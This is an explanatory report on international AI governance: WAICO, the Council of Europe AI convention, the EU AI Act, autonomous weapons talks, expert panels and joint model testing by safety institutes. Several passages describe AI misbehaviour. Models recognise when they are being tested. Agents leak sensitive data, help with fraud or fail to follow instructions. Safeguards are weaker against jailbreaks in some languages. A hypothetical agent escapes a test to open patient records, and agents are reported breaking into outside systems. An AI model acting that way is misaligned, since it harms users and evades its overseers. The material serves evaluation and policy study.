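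Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, has gone through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help with capacity-building, align national strategies, rules and technical standards, and support open-source development. It is also meant to promote "convergence" with the work of the UN, although it is a separate body. For example, a health ministry looking for software to read chest X-rays might use WAICO to find a supplier and people to train its staff. The supplier would quite likely be Chinese, which would benefit China's industry and possibly the ministry too.

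The agreement is a treaty that sets up an institution but, unlike the Council of Europe's convention, does not regulate AI. Members must pay contributions and may leave with a year's notice. Companies and individuals may also give money if the members approve. None of the functions Magliveras lists would let WAICO stop a developer from releasing a model. He suggests that it could one day issue binding principles, which would go well beyond aligning policies.

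China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. That gives the agreement two of the three approvals it needs. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the date of the Russian decree accepting the agreement and the date the agreement takes effect, probably because of a mix-up between the two.

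The low threshold could let very few countries make WAICO's first decisions. Its governing Council can meet when two thirds of the members attend, and it decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by two thirds of those voting. If all 38 signatories joined, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would carry a decision if all 26 voted. But if only one small country joined China and Russia at first, China and Russia could hold a valid meeting without it. In theory, they could settle the rules of procedure and the scale of contributions before a fourth country ratified.

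Chinese officials say WAICO supports the UN's work. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, while insisting that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO is formally open to every state, but China proposed it, hosts it and keeps its treaty documents, and has far more influence there than it could have among the UN's 193 member governments. If WAICO's members agree on positions in Shanghai beforehand, they could act as a bloc at the next Dialogue.

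### Talking before deciding

Critics say these bodies discuss AI without making decisions. Magliveras argues that the UN's AI initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that the UN is caught up in discussion, which leaves room for newcomers such as WAICO. Some UN officials partly agree. Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, said in Geneva that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the present political climate.

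Defenders reply that governments need a common agenda and common evidence before they can write rules. The ozone treaties are a fair precedent. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments agreed to cooperate on research and exchange information, but set no limits on the chemicals that deplete ozone. They adopted limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. If they had insisted on limits in 1985, they might not have agreed on a convention.

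Ozone was an easier case, though, because scientists could measure the damage, industry was finding substitutes, and the United States wanted an international agreement. On AI, the US government objects to global governance itself, and better evidence will not change that quickly.

Technical standards may be more promising because they can spread without a treaty. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Buyers in any country could ask suppliers to test against it, and suppliers that wanted the contract would have a reason to agree. Bilel Jamoussi, who helps run the ITU's standards work, called standards the most practical entry point for cooperation. According to Stokel-Walker, a Chinese state-backed institute leads the effort to put model evaluation into practice, and one Western engineer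 complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. Governments that stay out of this work because they see it as only talk may later find that their companies have to meet tests that others wrote.

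## Which rules are legally binding?

Very little of what the major powers have agreed about AI is legally binding. The only treaty that regulates the technology, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, had not taken effect by early December 2026, and China was never part of it. The strictest binding rules on frontier models are in the AI Act, which the EU passed alone but which applies to any company that sells there. Governments agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years writing a text on weapons that choose their own targets, but did not decide whether it will be binding.

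### What the Council of Europe's treaty requires

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it creates no new rights. Its aim, according to the accompanying report (Council of Europe, 2024), is to help governments apply the human rights obligations they already have.

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to decide who receives a disability benefit. The treaty text in the Council of the EU's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) would require the government to assess the system's risks to people's rights, keep monitoring and recording those risks and, "where appropriate", test the system before its first use. The government would also have to give anyone who lost the benefit enough information to contest the decision,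 and let them complain to an authority. An independent body would have to oversee compliance with these duties. Each government must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights.

The treaty has no court, inspectors or fines of its own. Governments must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, but governments that disagree must settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means.

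These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, including a developer that sells a chatbot to the public, each government can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must declare its choice and may change it later. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in a Dutch government database of treaties, shows that Norway chose to apply the obligations and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU said it would apply the obligations to companies through the AI Act.

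According to the Council of Europe's report, the other measures can be voluntary, and a government need not pass a new law. It could therefore meet a binding duty by persuading its developers to follow a code of conduct. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) describes a February meeting that focused on implementing the treaty through measures such as voluntary declarations by individual industries, codes of ethics and standards.

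Earlier drafts of the convention were stricter. Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, compared the published versions in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that the first drafts covered private companies directly and gave people specific rights, such as having a human review a decision. The negotiators dropped both in the July 2023 draft. Civil society groups complained that the involvement of countries such as the United States had weakened the text, but the talks were confidential, and Stoyanova notes that any one government's influence is hard to document.

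Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group said the treaty is not especially binding because it gives governments a choice over private companies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. Stoyanova argues that general wording does not necessarily weaken the obligations, because governments must interpret the treaty consistently with human rights law. Her argument works well for the welfare office, since courts have long experience of unfair benefit decisions. It is less useful for a frontier model that might assist a cyberattack, because human rights courts have said little about what a developer should test for.

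### What the treaty leaves out

The convention does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, whether an agency or a private contractor carries them out. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". Governments that use the exemption must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions, but their intelligence agencies need not follow the convention's rules on testing, record-keeping and complaints.

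Systems used for both security and other purposes are only partly exempt. If a police force and an intelligence agency use the same facial recognition software, the treaty still covers its use in ordinary police work, as long as national security is not at stake. The treaty does not define national security interests, so the scope of the exemption depends largely on how broadly a government defines them.

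Another exemption covers research and development on systems not yet available for use. This matters for loss of control because dangerous behaviour may first appear in a developer's laboratory. The exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, and an agent that escaped from a test and opened patients' records would probably meet that condition. But to prevent such an escape, a government would have to decide before the test that it was risky enough for the treaty to apply.

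### Why it is not in force

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. The Dutch database's copy of 23 October 2026 lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. Even if four more had ratified the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027. Some websites wrongly say that it is already in force.

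The European Parliament approved the EU's own ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from member states, and none of the EU's 27 countries had signed separately. The missing ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

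Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two reasons for the delay in ratifying the convention. Ratifying takes much longer than signing because it requires parliamentary votes, legal checks and sometimes new laws. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would start interpreting the treaty and monitoring how they carry it out. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mostly lets governments express support for its values.

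A signature still has some legal effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose before ratifying it, unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join. The United States' signature, made under Biden, has little practical effect because ratification would normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI.

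China cannot currently sign the treaty, which is open only to the EU, members of the Council of Europe and the non-member states that helped draft it. Once the treaty is in force, the Council of Europe could invite other countries to join, but only if all the existing parties agreed.

### The AI Act and frontier models

Unlike the convention, the AI Act is already in force. Its duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

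Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, tell the businesses that build on a model what it can and cannot do, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose a "systemic risk".

A model poses a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The law presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (individual calculations by computer chips). Running 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 10,000 chips would reach that total in about 29 days. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing a systemic risk.

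Officials can apply this threshold before they know what a model can do, which is its main advantage. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer can make a smaller model more capable by training it on a larger model's answers or by letting it work longer on each question. The thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul were meant to describe the danger itself, such as real help with a chemical weapon.

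Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their computers against theft and intrusion.

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the law, while other companies must show this in another way.

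By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, objecting to legal uncertainty and to measures that it said went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market.

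### Selling an American model in Europe

A hypothetical developer in Texas is training a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and wants to sell it to European businesses. The developer has signed the code of practice.

1. **Notify the Commission.** The developer knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long, so it can tell that the model will pass the threshold before training ends. It has two weeks from then to notify the Commission.
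2. **Appoint a representative.** Before release, it must authorise someone established in the EU to keep the documents and deal with officials.
3. **Test the model.** Under the code, it must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. It must normally bring in independent evaluators as well. It then compares the results with limits that it set in advance in its own safety framework.
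4. **Prepare the paperwork.** The developer completes its documentation and copyright policy and publishes the summary of its training data. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and on why it considers them acceptable.
5. **Release the model.** The company does not need a licence and does not have to wait for the Commission to approve its report.
6. **Report incidents.** If the model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the code gives the developer two days to make a first report. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

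Much of this resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, but the Commission can now overrule the company. For example, if the Texan company decided that a filter had made its model safe enough, the Commission could test the filter, find it inadequate and order the company to improve it or leave the market.

The incident rule also legally requires the developer to tell a public authority what happened, a duty that the channel between Washington and Beijing does not impose. The rule does not require the Commission to warn China.

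The company can avoid all these duties by not offering the model in Europe, or delay them by releasing it there later. If it sells there, it will probably not build a separate model for Europe, so customers elsewhere may benefit from the same tests. Lawyers call this the "Brussels effect". It depends on the European market being worth the effort of complying, and it does not apply to a model that a company or government keeps for its own use.

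### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act also excludes military uses, so neither it nor the Council of Europe's convention limits AI in war. The laws of war still apply, so an army that uses AI must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need specific rules.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

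The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. Its five protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements for a possible text on autonomous weapons but left its legal form open, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026).

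Campaigners hoped that the treaty's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November, would lead to negotiations based on those elements. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a binding treaty. The experts have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding text by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

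The parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed tighter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules either. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty. The Red Cross counted 163 states in favor of a UN resolution in October that called for negotiating "an instrument". The resolution probably drew more support partly because a government can back "an instrument" without accepting a treaty.

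China's position is harder to classify. It has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But the weapons it has described as unacceptable are ones that, among other things, cannot be switched off once started and learn to act in ways humans did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would restrict China very little.

Even a strong protocol might miss some of the most disputed uses of AI in war. Journalists have reported that the Israeli army used two systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to help generate lists of people and places to attack in Gaza. Prompt Media points out that these systems support targeting decisions and are not necessarily autonomous weapons. If an officer has to approve each name, a rule against weapons that attack without human intervention would not apply, even if the approval takes only a few seconds.

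### Military declarations and summits

Governments have also used voluntary texts to address military AI more widely. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short Call to Action there, in which they recognised the risks and called for more discussion.

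The United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at the same summit. Governments that endorse it say they will review the legality of new military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators and test the systems rigorously. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version included human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 revision did not. The United States and China reached their separate nuclear understanding a year later.

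| Text or decision | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 governments | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, February 2023, revised that November | 58 governments by late 2024 | Led and endorsed | Did not endorse |
| First UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions | Voted for | Abstained |
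| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 governments | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of about 85 governments present | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Review conference on conventional weapons, Geneva, November 2026 | Consensus | Did not block | Did not block |

The Seoul text was more detailed than the one from The Hague, and China did not endorse it. By the summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States had also withdrawn its support. At the UN, it voted against the annual resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025 after supporting the first one. Neither country broke a legal duty by withdrawing its support, because none of these texts had created one.

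### Do voluntary texts lead to law?

Supporters of voluntary texts say that they help prepare for later laws, because governments can test wording at little risk and legislators can then adopt what works. The Council of Europe's treaty is some evidence for this. Its negotiators drew on the G7's Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration, as well as the OECD's definition of an AI system, according to its explanatory report. A year after companies promised safety frameworks in Seoul, the EU included such frameworks in its code of practice, as a way to meet legal duties that are enforced by fines. In 2025 California also passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and follow them.

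Critics answer that a voluntary text can give a government a reason not to legislate. The government can cite the promise to show that it has acted, and companies can say that a law would only duplicate what they already do. Jimoh's account of the convention suggests that even a treaty can work this way, since governments improve their reputation as soon as they sign. Under the convention's rule on private companies, a government can also use voluntary promises to fulfil a legal duty. On autonomous weapons, the United States led a political declaration while resisting a binding treaty, and after 13 years of discussion there is still none.

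Voluntary texts became law where a single legislature already wanted to regulate and had the power to do so, as in the EU and California. No voluntary text on AI has yet become a binding rule among rival powers, and support for the texts on military AI fell as they became more specific. Voluntary texts can save negotiators time once governments want a law, but there is little sign that they make governments want one.

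The history of conventional weapons suggests that governments accept binding bans more readily when a weapon is repellent and not especially useful. In 1995 they used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to ban blinding lasers, which fit that description, before any army had deployed them widely. The United States and China both accepted the ban. Landmines were more useful, and the convention produced only partial limits on them. A group of governments then negotiated a full ban separately and signed it in 1997, but the United States, China and Russia never joined.

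Many militaries regard autonomous weapons as useful, so the landmine case is probably the better guide. If the experts cannot agree on a binding protocol by 2028, the states that want one could write a treaty without the main military powers, as happened with landmines. It would bind the states that joined and might make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere, but it would not stop the United States, China or Russia from building them.

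## How do governments study advanced AI together?

Governments study advanced AI together by commissioning experts to assess the published evidence and by having their safety institutes test models jointly. The International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel assess the evidence, while a network with ten members runs the tests. None of the three has the full support of both the United States and China. China supports the report and the panel but does not belong to the network. The United States belongs to the network, but it voted against the UN panel and did not nominate an adviser for the 2026 safety report.

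### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* so that they could argue from the same facts. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs a team of more than 30 writers, many of them from universities and research institutes. Staff from the British AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, support the writers, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

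Governments take part by nominating advisers. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one for the 2026 edition. The advisers comment on a full draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The writers then decide which comments to accept. A government can object to a paragraph through its adviser, but it cannot have the paragraph removed.

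The report lists China, India and Saudi Arabia among the nominating countries, but not the United States, and gives no reason for the US absence. Many American academics helped write or review the text, so the absence weakens the report's political standing more than its expertise.

The writers describe the competing views where experts disagree. For example, they report that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those AI replaces, while others expect employment and wages to fall significantly. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government, so a government can nominate an adviser and still reject the findings.

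The main conclusions of the 2026 edition are:

- **Abilities:** AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems still fail at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.
- **Misuse:** Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.
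- **Loss of control:** Current systems could not yet escape human control in a way that left no clear path to regaining it, but they were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously.
- **Testing:** Models more often recognise that they are in a test, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.
- **Risk management:** Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary.

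This edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so its conclusions describe that year's models. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. The narrower scope was meant to focus on risks from the most capable models and to complement the UN panel, which has a wider remit.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the same 2025 resolution as its Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve for three years and include two Americans and two Chinese.

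The United Nations General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained in the recorded vote, which the United States had requested, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

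The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, saying the expert had a management role at a leading state-owned bank and so might have a conflict of interest. Britain voted in favour and urged the panel's members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

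The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, have contributed money or other help. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about three months after its first meeting. The UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* gives its central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The report's more specific findings include these:

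- Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share.
- Science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and there are more and more cases in which they have not.
- The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent.
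- Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages.
- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to company codes, but few people measure whether they work.

The panel also lists questions it cannot yet answer. For example, studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but the panel says the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

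The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This wording let 40 people finish quickly, but readers cannot tell from it whether, for example, the American and Chinese members disagreed about a particular finding.

The two expert bodies overlap, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and two more members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the safety report. The panel also cites the safety report for several claims about testing and governance.

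### How they compare with the climate panel

People often describe both bodies as AI versions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. All three review existing studies rather than carry out new ones, but governments have far more control over the IPCC's main conclusions.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | IPCC |
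|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at Bletchley Park, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Two UN bodies, 1988 |
| Subject | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
| Authors | Independent writers under a chair | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | Scientists, mostly from government nominations |
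| Governments' role in the text | Their nominees comment on a draft | No approval of the text | Approve the summary line by line |
| Main reports | Yearly so far | Yearly, with shorter briefs | Every five to eight years |

Line-by-line approval is slow and can weaken a text. In 2014, governments approving an IPCC summary removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. But a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later. If the UN's AI panel worked this way, American and Chinese diplomats would negotiate over the warning that safeguards cannot keep pace. They would probably soften it, but their governments would then find it harder to ignore.

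The speed of AI development is a good reason not to copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A climate assessment is still useful after five years because the physics has not changed, but a five-year-old AI report would describe models that few people still use.

The UN panel has adopted the IPCC's promise to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but its preliminary report sometimes comes close to doing so. The report says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments, scientists and developers. The US government already suspects the UN of trying to regulate AI, and these passages will not reassure it. The safety report, by contrast, makes no specific policy recommendations.

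### What a safety institute does to a model

Expert panels depend on tests run by others. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur break into a company's network. It would work roughly like this:

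1. **Get access.** Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights. For a closed model, the institute usually needs the developer's cooperation to test it before release.
2. **Choose the tasks.** The staff might build a practice network with known weaknesses and hide a password inside it.
3. **Draw out the model's abilities.** They give it software tools, clear instructions and several attempts, because a determined criminal would do the same. Testers call this *elicitation*.
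4. **Score the results.** A program can check whether the model found the password. For less clear-cut results, such as whether an answer is harmful, the institute uses human reviewers or a second AI model as a judge.
5. **Read the record.** Staff look for signs that the model failed because of broken equipment, or that it realised it was in a test.
6. **Report.** The institute tells the developer and its own government what it found, and may publish some of it.

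Most institutes cannot stop the release of a model, whatever they find. The EU's AI Office is unusual because it is part of the European Commission, which can order a model off the market.

### The international network

The institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator for 2026. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops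 "safety", which the Trump administration had also removed from the US institute's name.

China is not a member, and the network has not said in its published accounts whether China ever asked to join. Chinese research bodies set up their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The network has relied on Singapore and Australia, rather than a Chinese institute, to test models in Mandarin.

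According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agree that evaluators should say what each test is for, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, and report how uncertain the results are. They have not settled how much to publish, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could also help an attacker. In 2026 the members completed their first guidance on good practice, which is non-binding advice for outside evaluators.

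### Three joint tests

According to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the members began in November 2024 with a pilot that tested one model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. They aimed more to compare methods than to judge the model.

A second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore led tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). An AI judge scored the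 answers, and people who knew each language checked them.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models gave a warning but then provided part of the harmful instructions. Most results came from a single run, so small differences between languages may not mean much.

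The third exercise tested agents rather than chatbots. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, which tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of the English tasks. The best rate in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other, while some scores in the earlier chatbot exercise had reached 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the figures do not measure exactly how much riskier agents are, but a gap this large suggests that a model that responds safely in conversation may act unsafely once it can send emails and move money.

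The United States belongs to the network but is not named as a participant in the second or third exercise. The participants also had unequal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises the language exercise as "extractive collaboration", because Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them but did not choose the models or define the measures. Kenya contributed new tasks and tools to the third exercise, but its government would still need computing power and staff to test a model on its own.

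### Why the same model gets different scores

Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt. A French institute allows one attempt and reports a score of 30 per cent. A Japanese institute allows ten and counts a success if any of them works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 per cent, so the Japanese score is about 97 per cent. Both scores are correct, but a minister who saw only the scores would think the institutes disagreed.

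Other testing choices can affect results too. In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU varied the settings for two models. When they raised the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, one model became less accurate while the other barely changed. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so a more reliable set-up might have produced higher scores.

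The choice of judge can also change a test's result. The two AI judges in the third exercise disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. An institute that relied on a lenient judge would rate the same model as safer than an institute that used human reviewers would.

South Korea and Singapore deliberately built separate systems to test AI agents on the same 12 office tasks, as Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. In both systems, another AI model played the user. In the Korean system the agent had to decide when to ask the user a question, while the Singaporean system alternated between agent and user automatically, so an agent that rarely asks questions could do worse in the Korean system. None of the three agents they tested completed every task both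 correctly and safely.

Baek and colleagues also point out that an incompetent agent can look safe. For example, if it never manages to send an email, it cannot send a patient's records to the wrong person. They left such cases out of the safety score and counted them separately. An institute that counted them as passes would give a better safety score to an agent that completed less of its task.

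Common methods would remove some of these differences, which is why G7 ministers want risk assessments that governments can compare. But if all governments used identical tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and every country would miss the same dangers.

### When the evidence comes too late

Both expert bodies describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stresses the danger of waiting, because the evidence may come too late to be used.

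AI's rapid progress makes this worse, because an annual report soon falls out of date. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the systems can handle tasks three to eight times as long after a year. The panel plans to publish short briefs between its annual reports. The next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue.

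Delays matter more when a decision cannot be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cannot recall an open-weight model, because people all over the world may have copied it, so evidence of danger that arrives six months after release is of limited use. On jobs, by contrast, governments can wait to see whether the American or the Danish pattern spreads and change their training or tax policies as they learn more, although some young workers would lose out in the meantime.

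Governments could shorten the delay by deciding in advance how they would respond to a test result. UK AISI reports that the French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change the next step. Governments have not done this for their joint tests. The second and third exercises were mainly about improving methods, and the institutes did not reveal which model got which score, so no government could have used the published results to act against a particular model.

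## How do the talks deal with misuse and loss of control?

Governments have agreed on more practical measures against misuse than against loss of control. Their cybersecurity agencies have published joint advice on securing AI systems, G7 finance ministries plan an exercise simulating an AI-driven cyberattack, and G7 digital ministers support common principles for protecting children online. On chemical and biological weapons, governments have mostly asked developers to test their models. Loss of control had almost disappeared from the main international texts by early 2026, but it returned that autumn after companies' AI agents broke into outside computer systems.

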